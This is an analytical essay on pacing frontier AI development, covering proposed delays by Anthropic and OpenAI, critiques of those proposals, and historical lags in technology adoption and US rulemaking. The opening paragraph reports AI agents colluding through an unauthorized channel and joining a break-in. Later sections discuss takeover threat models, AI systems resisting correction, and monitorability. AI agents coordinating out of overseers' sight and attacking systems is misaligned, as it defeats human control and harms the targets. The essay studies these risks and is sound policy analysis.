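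If misalignment is the main danger, the speed of courts and legislatures looks like the wrong benchmark. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's findings that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 joined the break-in. A good court could order compensation after such an attack, but it would be useless against a system that nobody could switch off.

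The two timescales also have different causes. An agency needs months or years to make a rule because it has to publish a draft, read comments and survive lawsuits. Alignment takes as long as researchers need to find methods that work, and nobody has shown a link between the two timescales. A regulator could finish a rule in three years while alignment took thirty years or three months. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thought research on AI risks and their remedies could easily take decades to mature. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expects AI systems to help a lot with alignment research, which might shorten the wait.

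### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI development should slow down. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, provided that developers used the time to advance alignment.

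Amodei thinks the pause that some people demanded in 2023 made little sense. The models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay would help safety research more now than it would have then. His point also counts against a very long pause, because researchers might run out of things to learn from the models they had.

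He returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a law and announced some steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The main measures are:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and alignment research is exempt.
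- A law would make every frontier developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.
- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

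According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

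The capability thresholds matter most for the choice of yardstick because the delay they impose has no fixed length. A developer could continue as soon as it produced convincing evidence, but would have to wait indefinitely if it never did. The idea descends from the if-then commitments described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place or delay. Amodei would have an agency set the thresholds and proposes no values himself, so his plan does not yet imply a particular rate of progress.

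### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It overlaps with Amodei's plan, though it does not mention Anthropic. OpenAI proposes limiting how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, and raising the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Under the proposal, the test for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can oversee what a model is doing.

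OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*. The model's loss, *L*, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens, and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Exame reports that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5, equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

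OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits of this kind on 22 November. He expects new capabilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between about two equally likely tokens, but he does not know what those capabilities will be. The range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants companies to adopt. He gave no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

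Perplexity would be hard to turn into a rule. Companies test on different data, and training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier. A developer could keep to a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the test text is private. It also notes that OpenAI relies on an agreement between companies and does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

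### Whether a slower pace is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic will build six more generations of its Claude models before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison, and he advises stopping the car.

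Even 84 days is an overestimate, because Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that research stops during each wait. In practice, Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If the new model would make research *f* times as fast, then *w* days of research with the old model are equivalent to *w*/*f* days with the new one, and the real delay is *w* × (1 − 1/*f*). If *f* is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays progress by less than five days, or 28 days over six generations. The proposed 90-day wait would gain 180 days over the same six generations. Each wait would have to last about six months to gain even the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two".

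This arithmetic leaves out another purpose of the wait, which is to give people a chance to find out whether a model is misaligned before it influences its successor, though fourteen days is not long for that.

Häggström's moral objection applies whatever the number of days. Amodei wants a longer wait but will not impose it on Anthropic unless competitors accept it too, while Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against this position, while thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it. Whether SURA is wise depends largely on how others would respond. A company that stops alone might hand the lead to less careful developers, or it might convince governments that the danger is real.

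The best-known case for stopping altogether is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers cannot directly choose a modern AI's goals because they train it rather than design it line by line. Training rewards behavior, and the drives that produce good behavior in training may produce different behavior later, just as a human taste for sugar that evolved when food was scarce now leads people to consume artificial sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligent system with odd goals would have reasons to acquire resources and resist correction, and the means to succeed. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, so the first real test comes when failure is already fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on further progress toward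 superintelligence, with monitoring even of fairly small collections of advanced chips.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. If methods that work on one generation usually work on the next, developers can proceed gradually and correct their mistakes, but if those methods fail suddenly once a system is able to take over, a careful pace only postpones the disaster. Experiments on weaker models can make one of these possibilities more plausible but cannot settle which is true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that safety should set the pace, but they think this currently means halting development.

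According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In a separate response to the November essay, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would find out in time.

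### Why safety research needs institutions

The safety yardstick also depends partly on institutions. Nearly everything in Amodei's proposed law needs a public body to carry it out. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, regulators would block dangerous ones, and an agency would set the thresholds. He wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and he does not think self-regulation is enough. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that, under his September plan, even an agreement between companies on common safety standards might need a US government exemption from antitrust law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had described these same institutions as slow, comparing them to a talking tree that takes a whole day to say hello.

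Without such bodies, the company that profits from a model also decides whether it is safe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company itself decides which research counts as capability research and which as exempt safety research. The writer still believes some delay took place, because Anthropic also reported one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law.

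Companies can also revise their promises. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of its safety scale by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level protections without the detailed fourth-level definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for government, universities and civil society to help set and oversee such thresholds.

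Amodei's partial answer is embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. A White House accord in September advocated similar steps. But thezvi says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless somebody can act on a bad result.

This dependence supports a delay while governments build the necessary bodies, but it does not show that AI should always advance at the speed of legislation. Once a testing agency has staff, legal powers and access to models, it might examine each new model in weeks, even if Congress took years to create the agency.

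### Harm from systems that behave well

A stronger objection to pacing AI by safety research is that solving misalignment would leave some serious dangers in place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes one. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, that need would weaken, and people could slowly lose influence even if no AI system deceived or attacked them.

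Each step might look sensible. A bank replaces an expensive department with AI, a ministry hands its casework to a faster system, and competitors that refuse to follow fall behind. People whose labor is no longer needed have less money and political influence, so they find it harder to change the rules that weakened them. Aligning each system with its user might not help, because a company's AI could faithfully serve the company while the public lost power.

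States that live on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison. Many respond poorly to their citizens, whose taxes they hardly need, but Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained democratic. That example favors building institutions first. Gradual disempowerment is still largely a theoretical argument, though. People might keep their votes and property, and capable AI advisers might help them notice that they are losing influence and resist it. Slower progress would help only if people used the time to protect their influence, for example by spreading ownership of AI or changing how the state raises money.

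OpenAI raises a similar worry when it warns that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, but its explanation is that a system could become too intelligent for people to understand. In both cases, people could lose control even if a developer passed every test for misalignment.

### The stricter yardstick binds

If safety research and institutional adaptation are both valid benchmarks, AI should not advance until it satisfies both. Suppose developers need one year to build the next level of capability, researchers need two to show that it is safe, and institutions need five to prepare for it. If all three start together, the next level should arrive after the longest of these times, which is five years. Institutions then set the pace, and a breakthrough that cut the safety research to six months would not justify going any faster. If the safety research took ten years instead,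 quicker legislatures would make no difference. If institutions cannot begin until the safety results are in, the research and preparation times add up, and the wait in the first example is seven years.

The stricter yardstick can change from one level to the next. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman expected monitorability and alignment to limit progress at first, but thought society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. The stricter yardstick can also differ between activities. A misaligned model may be dangerous inside the company that trained it, so *s* applies to training and internal use. Most job losses come after release, so for that harm *h* need only delay release.

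Past technologies can help estimate how fast institutions adapt (*h*), but they reveal almost nothing about how fast safety research advances (*s*). To estimate *s*, researchers could train hidden goals into models and record how often independent auditors find them before a deadline. If auditors succeeded reliably on each new generation but no agency had the power to act on their findings, institutions would be the tighter limit. Safety research would be the tighter limit if a well-staffed regulator could block a model but its experts could not tell whether the model was safe.

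The causes of accidents are further evidence, since accidents that known precautions would have prevented suggest weak enforcement or too little effort, while those that no known method could have prevented suggest missing research. Anthropic says the pretraining delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. At least some of its risk therefore came from problems that engineers already knew how to fix, although the count doesn't measure how serious they were.

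The tighter limit could also change over time. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, *s* will get longer with each generation, and safety research could become the tighter limit even if institutions are slower today. But if AI takes over much of alignment research and does it well, *s* could shrink to weeks while elections and lawsuits take as long as before.

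## How adaptation lags are measured, and what electricity and computing show

As with leaded gasoline, the length of an adaptation lag depends on which dates a historian chooses. American steamboats, for example, had boilers that tended to explode. An inventor patented a steamboat design in 1788, Robert Fulton began regular service on the Hudson in 1807, and an explosion aboard the *Washington* killed several people in 1816. Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one, with federal inspectors and licensed engineers, in 1852. The lag is 22 years if measured from the explosion to the first law, and 64 years if measured from the patent to the stronger law.

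Researchers can measure an adaptation lag from an invention, its first sale, its mass use, or the first demonstration that it causes harm. They can end the measurement when a law passes, when officials enforce it, or when fewer people get hurt. Measuring from the invention includes years when hardly anyone owned the technology and there was little to regulate. Measuring from the demonstrated harm is fairer to officials, but it leaves out the time when people suffered without knowing why. For limiting the pace of AI, the most useful interval probably runs from the first serious harm to the point where the harm declines. Those dates are also the hardest to establish, whereas the dates of patents and statutes are on record.

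Forecasts about AI also vary with the end point. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording, since rephrasing a question about a single milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

### Missing cases and famous ones

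Averages of past lags also depend on which cases the compiler includes. A lag has an end date only if institutions responded, so harms that never got a response are left out, which makes institutions look faster than they were. Histories of technology bias the average the other way because they focus on scandals. Many books cover leaded gasoline and asbestos, but hardly anyone writes about a safety standard that engineers agreed on in two years and everyone then followed. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

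When a medical study ends with some patients still alive, statisticians handle the missing end dates with survival analysis. The same method works for laws. Suppose a researcher follows ten harmful products. A legislature acts on one after 4 years and on another after 12. When the study ends, three more have no law after only 8 years on sale, and the other five have none after 30. The average of the two completed lags is 8 years, but it leaves out the eight products that still have no law.

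A survival analyst would instead calculate, each time a law passed, what share of the products still under observation it covered. In year 4, the first law covers one of ten products, leaving 90 percent waiting. By year 12, the three newer products have dropped out of the count, so the second law covers one of six. That leaves five sixths of 90 percent, or 75 percent, still waiting, and this share doesn't change through year 30. Since most of the products are still waiting after 30 years, the typical lag is longer than 30 years, not eight.

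This works only if the newer products resemble the older ones, and it cannot correct the bias in a list drawn from famous scandals. To avoid that bias, the researcher would have to start with a list from before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every pesticide on sale in a certain year.

### Fitting an S-curve

Economists who study diffusion usually have a different kind of data, the share of possible users who have taken up a technology by each year. These shares often trace an S, with slow growth at first, fast growth in the middle, and slow growth again as the last holdouts come round. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the method to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted such curves to the spread of hybrid corn across American farmland. The usual formula for the share in year *t* is:

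*c* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *b* × *t*)))

Here *c* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* sets the speed, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. The share reaches half its ceiling when *t* equals −*a*/*b* and takes about 4.4/*b* years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. Researchers can therefore use three numbers to describe a technology's whole spread and compare it with that of other technologies.

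The adoption curve ignores how much people use a technology. A household with a telephone counts once whether it makes two calls a month or two hundred. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S shape no longer fitted once they took the amount of use into account. This matters for AI because a simple count of users treats a firm that tries a chatbot the same as a firm that rebuilds its accounts department around one.

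### Electricity in the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882 from a station on Pearl Street in New York. Electricity probably first ran machinery in a factory the next year, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). At the time, a steam engine or water wheel turned a shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. The shafts and belts turned all day however many machines were working, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

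Manufacturers at first used electric motors to turn their existing shafts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines a shorter shaft and its own motor, so one department could work late without turning the whole plant's shafts. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving gave manufacturers little reason to rebuild a factory.

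The larger gains came from unit drive, which meant putting a motor on each machine. With the shafts gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes, and enlarge a department without rehanging anything. At a technical meeting in 1901, the engineer Francis Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was an enthusiast, and his figures came from firms that had chosen to convert. By 1904, though, most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools.

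Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent that passes through the 1909 and 1929 figures comes within about a point of the 1919 figure. On that curve, the motors' share takes 37 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. A forecaster in 1909 who fitted the same kind of curve to the first two figures would have predicted about 68 percent for 1919 and 93 percent for 1929, both about 15 points too high.

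Devine explains why the change took so long. Few manufacturers would scrap equipment that still worked, so unit drive spread mainly through new plants. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for a motor. Utilities also needed the steam turbine to supply cheap electricity, and it did not become the dominant type of engine until around 1917. Even F. H. Penney of General Electric was still recommending shared shafts for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

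Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, but it rose by about half in the 1920s. Devine credits much of this to unit drive.

The evidence that unit drive caused the jump in factory productivity is mostly that the timing fits. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used which system, so Devine dated the spread of unit drive from engineering debates, textbooks and the growth of utilities. In the same years, other manufacturers were copying the moving assembly line that Ford had introduced in 1913. Part of the jump was also bookkeeping. When a factory switched from generating its own electricity to buying it, the labor and machinery that produced the power moved into a utility's accounts, and the factory looked more productive.

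The length of electricity's lag depends on which of these events one chooses:

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1882: Edison sells electric power | 1883: a factory probably first uses it to run machinery | 1 year |
| 1892: Westinghouse markets the alternating-current motor | 1919: motors make up more than half of factory drive capacity | 27 years |
| 1882: Edison sells electric power | 1929: the end of the decade in which unit drive became standard and productivity jumped | 47 years |

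All three lags are valid. The shortest is the time until somebody could use the invention, and the longest is the time until industry had reorganized around it. Engineers understood the advantages of unit drive about 20 years before the gains appeared in national figures, so most of the second half of the longest lag was spent replacing equipment and redesigning plants.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

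The electrical story became well known because computers puzzled economists in the 1980s. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were turning up everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a remark now known as the Solow paradox. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David (1990) described a generation that had learned to gauge technical progress by productivity growth, then watched that growth nearly vanish during a wave of inventions in microelectronics and communications. He pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about electricity. David (1989) had cautioned that the comparison would have many limitations if people took it very literally.

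The productivity gains came soon after. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by close to 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then slowed again. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University objected that much of the acceleration came from manufacturing computers, which were improving fast, rather than from the offices that bought them. Later figures weakened his objection by showing large gains in retail and wholesale trade, where companies such as Walmart had rebuilt their supply chains around computers.

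The length of computing's adaptation lag depends on the starting date. If the lag ended in 1995, it lasted 44 years from the Census Bureau's receipt of the first Univac in 1951, 24 years from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, or 14 years from the IBM PC in 1981. Only the earliest starting date gives a lag close to electricity's four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, based partly on these histories, but two technologies and a free choice of starting dates cannot establish that such changes take forty years.

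A new technology can make productivity look worse at first. As the newsletter essay *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains, businesses and workers have to spend time and money learning to use it before their output rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a way to measure this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that much of the early spending creates intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and software written in-house, which national accounts mostly miss.

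Suppose a company with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although those ten people are producing something valuable. Two years later, all 100 workers are back at their old jobs and make 120 units a day with the new procedures. Statisticians record a 20 percent gain over the original level but overlook the investment that helped produce it. On a chart, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, dipping below true productivity and later growing faster than it.

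Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16 percent above the official level if it included the intangible assets connected with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of these assets partly from the stock market, and investors can be wrong about what a company's software and know-how are worth. If the estimate is roughly right, measuring the adaptation lag up to the point when official productivity picks up makes it too long, because that period includes years of useful reorganization that the official figures missed.

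### How long technologies took to cross borders

Researchers who study a single case have a lot of room to choose its dates, so some economists have estimated lags for many technologies at once. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, although the median was 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) puts the average at 45.

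No direct record was available for most arrival dates, so they were inferred from growth in the technology's use. In the model, use grows very fast just after a technology reaches a country, then more slowly. The logarithm of use includes a term proportional to ln(*t* − *T*), where *t* is the current year and *T* is the year of arrival. This term's contribution to growth is proportional to 1/(*t* − *T*), so it is ten times as large five years after arrival as fifty years after. If a country's merchant fleet was still expanding unusually fast in 1930, the model would therefore give a late arrival date for steamships there.

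This can produce implausible dates. The model dates Japan's adoption of steam and motor ships to 1901, though Mitsubishi was already running steamships in the 1870s. Comin and Hobijn also discarded 394 of their 1,278 combinations of country and technology because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. They attribute these estimates to noisy data, wars, and records that began long after the technology had arrived. The averages are probably more reliable than any one country's date, if the discarded cases were not unusually slow or fast.

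Fink and colleagues, of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. Only 57 percent of their estimates were precise and plausible enough to use. Some of their averages show how much the starting event matters:

| Technology | Event that starts the count | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | First regular railway service, 1825 | 75 years |
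| Telephone | Bell's invention, 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | Pearl Street power station, 1882 | 49 years |
| Solar power | Silicon solar cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | First computer with a microprocessor, 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | Introduction of the TCP/IP protocol, 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

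Electric cars were on American streets in the 1890s, so their lag could easily be more than a century. The internet's lag would be 20 years if the count began in 1969 with its predecessor, the ARPANET. The 4G figure includes everyone within reach of a signal, even people who don't own a phone that can use it.

Newer technologies have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that for each decade later a technology was invented, countries adopted it about 4.3 years sooner after its invention, and that this trend was nearly the same before and after 1950. They add that it cannot continue forever. If the lag started at 50 years for electricity and kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s.

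Fink and colleagues instead estimate a percentage decline in the lag, so it never reaches zero. Worldwide, the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology first appeared, halving in roughly 62 years. In advanced economies, where most frontier AI companies are, it shrinks by only about 0.7 percent, halving in about a century. Much of the worldwide acceleration therefore came from poorer countries catching up.

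The most recent lags may also look short because not enough time has passed for long ones to appear. Data that end in 2023 cannot contain a 40-year lag for a mobile network launched in 2009, and they omit countries that have yet to build one. Fink and colleagues find a much steeper decline for technologies introduced after 1990, but the estimate depends on three generations of mobile networks and, for advanced economies, on only 12 observations. Their abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies since 2000, while their detailed results give 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G. The missing long lags do not explain the whole trend, since lags were already falling in the nineteenth century.

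*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the time a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people there then use it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do. A technology can therefore arrive quickly and still be used lightly for decades.

### First use of AI and reorganized work

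Generative AI has almost no lag if lag is measured by how long a technology takes to reach each country. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), the telegraph and the automobile took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Those users needed only an internet connection and a browser, which they already had.

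Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the survey question. When the US Census Bureau began asking businesses in September 2023 whether they used AI to produce goods or services, 3.7 percent said they did. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing, so its earlier and later results are not comparable. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that 88 percent of the organizations surveyed had used AI in at least one function during 2025, according to a commentary in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Part of the difference is probably due to who was surveyed, since the Census Bureau's sample includes many small businesses.

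Measures of the depth of adoption are lower. The same AI Index found that use of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was in single-digit percentages across almost every business function. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7 percent of working hours by August 2025, or a little over two hours of a 40-hour week. The National adds that relatively few companies have fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, but gives no percentage. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may have changed them considerably.

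The commentary also cites a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on familiar projects when they could use AI tools from early 2025, and concludes that the bottleneck is increasingly organizational. The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because it is better evidence about those tools and work on familiar code than about how companies organize themselves.

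Comparing AI's share of working hours with the electrical record makes AI look further along than it is. Motors made up less than 5 percent of factory drive capacity 17 years after Pearl Street, while people were using generative AI in more than 5 percent of working hours less than three years after ChatGPT's release. But an hour in which somebody uses AI is not an hour of work done by AI, and an employee can use a chatbot without the firm changing anything else. Many companies are like factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The counterpart of unit drive would be the share of work that firms have reorganized around AI, which is much harder to survey.

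AI might reorganize work faster than electricity did. A company can change its software more quickly than its buildings, and it does not have to wait for toolmakers to redesign their lathes. But it may have to change contracts, job descriptions and lines of responsibility. The steam turbine suddenly made electricity cheaper, and there is no obvious equivalent that would make these changes cheaper.

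### From factories to regulators

These lags mostly concern businesses, and courts and regulators have different reasons for being slow. A factory owner who adopted unit drive could keep the extra profit, and one who refused might lose customers to a rival. A court that misunderstands a new technology does not lose cases to a better court, so one might expect public institutions to adapt more slowly than firms. But much of the delay in electrification came from machinery that was too valuable to scrap, and legislatures have no such machinery to replace. A new law can also apply to every firm on the same day, whereas factories converted one at a time.

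The early rules for electricity came well before factories reorganized around it. Insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a set of safety rules for wiring, in 1897, 15 years after the Pearl Street station opened. Electric motors still made up less than 5 percent of factory drive capacity when the code was adopted. Wisconsin and New York put electric utilities under state commissions in 1907, more than a decade before unit drive became standard. Using the 47-year factory lag to estimate how long these bodies needed would have overestimated it by decades. Slow adoption may have helped them, because they could write rules while most factories still ran on steam.

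## How long legislatures and regulators take to make technology rules

The insurers and engineers who wrote the wiring code of 1897 could publish it as soon as they agreed on the text. A US federal agency usually has to publish a draft, invite written public comments, and then issue the final rule with an explanation. Congress laid down these steps, known as notice-and-comment rulemaking, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. *The US Rulemaking Process* (Lubbers, 2010) describes them as the minimum for most significant federal rules. Courts, presidents and later Congresses have added further requirements.

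### From statute to final rule

An agency can regulate only what a statute allows, and Congress has no deadline for passing one. Once an agency has the authority, its staff study the problem and decide whether to write a rule. This can be the slowest stage. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, has to show that every affected industry can meet a new standard and afford it. Its staff visit workplaces to find out, but usually only where the employer lets them in, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Writing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it take OSHA at least a year.

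Most agencies also have to estimate the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. They send drafts of significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which generally has 90 days to review them. Officials can extend the limit, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. One worker safety rule was under review there for three years, according to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*.

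The agency then publishes its proposal. The 1946 act sets no minimum time for comments, but a 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days for most rules. Staff have to answer the significant comments, revise the text and send it back to the White House. A major rule normally takes effect 60 days after the final version is published. Opponents can sue, and a defeat in court can delay a rule by years. After two court rulings against its early benzene standards, OSHA went seven years without issuing a permanent one.

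The comment period and the final wait add up to about four months. Two full White House reviews would bring the total to ten months. Staff spend the rest of the time on research, drafting, internal approvals or unrelated work.

### How long rules have taken

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 randomly selected major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. A later GAO study covered the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed from 1981 to 2010. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined a far larger group of some 2,700 Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1990. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) answers that paper partly with Wendy Wagner and colleagues' study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules.

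| Study | Rules | Start of work to final rule | Proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules from four agencies | Just over 4 years on average | About 1.6 years on average |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 OSHA standards | 7 years 9 months on average | 3 years 3 months on average |
| Wagner and colleagues, cited by Pierce | 90 EPA rules | About 5.5 years on average | 1.5 years on average |
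| Yackee and Yackee | Interior rules proposed 1976–1990 | Not measured | 90 percent within about 2 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 rules with large economic effects, 2005–2014 | Median of 401 days from first public listing | Not reported |

Individual rules vary widely around these averages. In GAO's 2009 sample, the Securities and Exchange Commission finished a rule on online shareholder forums in eight months, while the Food and Drug Administration spent nearly fourteen years on a rule about the format of prescription drug labels. Complexity explained only part of the difference, and some minor rules took as long as major ones. The starting dates were the agencies' own best estimates, and 16 rules cannot represent the whole government.

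Two rules in that sample dealt with fairly new technology. The Department of Transportation took just under four years to write a rule on crash data recorders in cars, and just under two to write one on private human spaceflight. The spaceflight rule was quick partly because it was narrow. Congress had largely barred the department from regulating passengers' safety, so the rule relied heavily on warning passengers of the risks and getting their written consent.

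OSHA took between 15 months and 19 years to issue a standard. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s. GAO counted only finished standards, which leaves out the slowest, such as the silica dust standard that OSHA began working on in 1997 and issued in 2016.

### Whether rulemaking has ossified

Since the early 1990s, many American legal scholars have argued that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that courts, presidents and Congress have imposed so many requirements that agencies can't issue needed rules in a reasonable time. Many blame the courts most, because judges began to demand much longer justifications than the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires.

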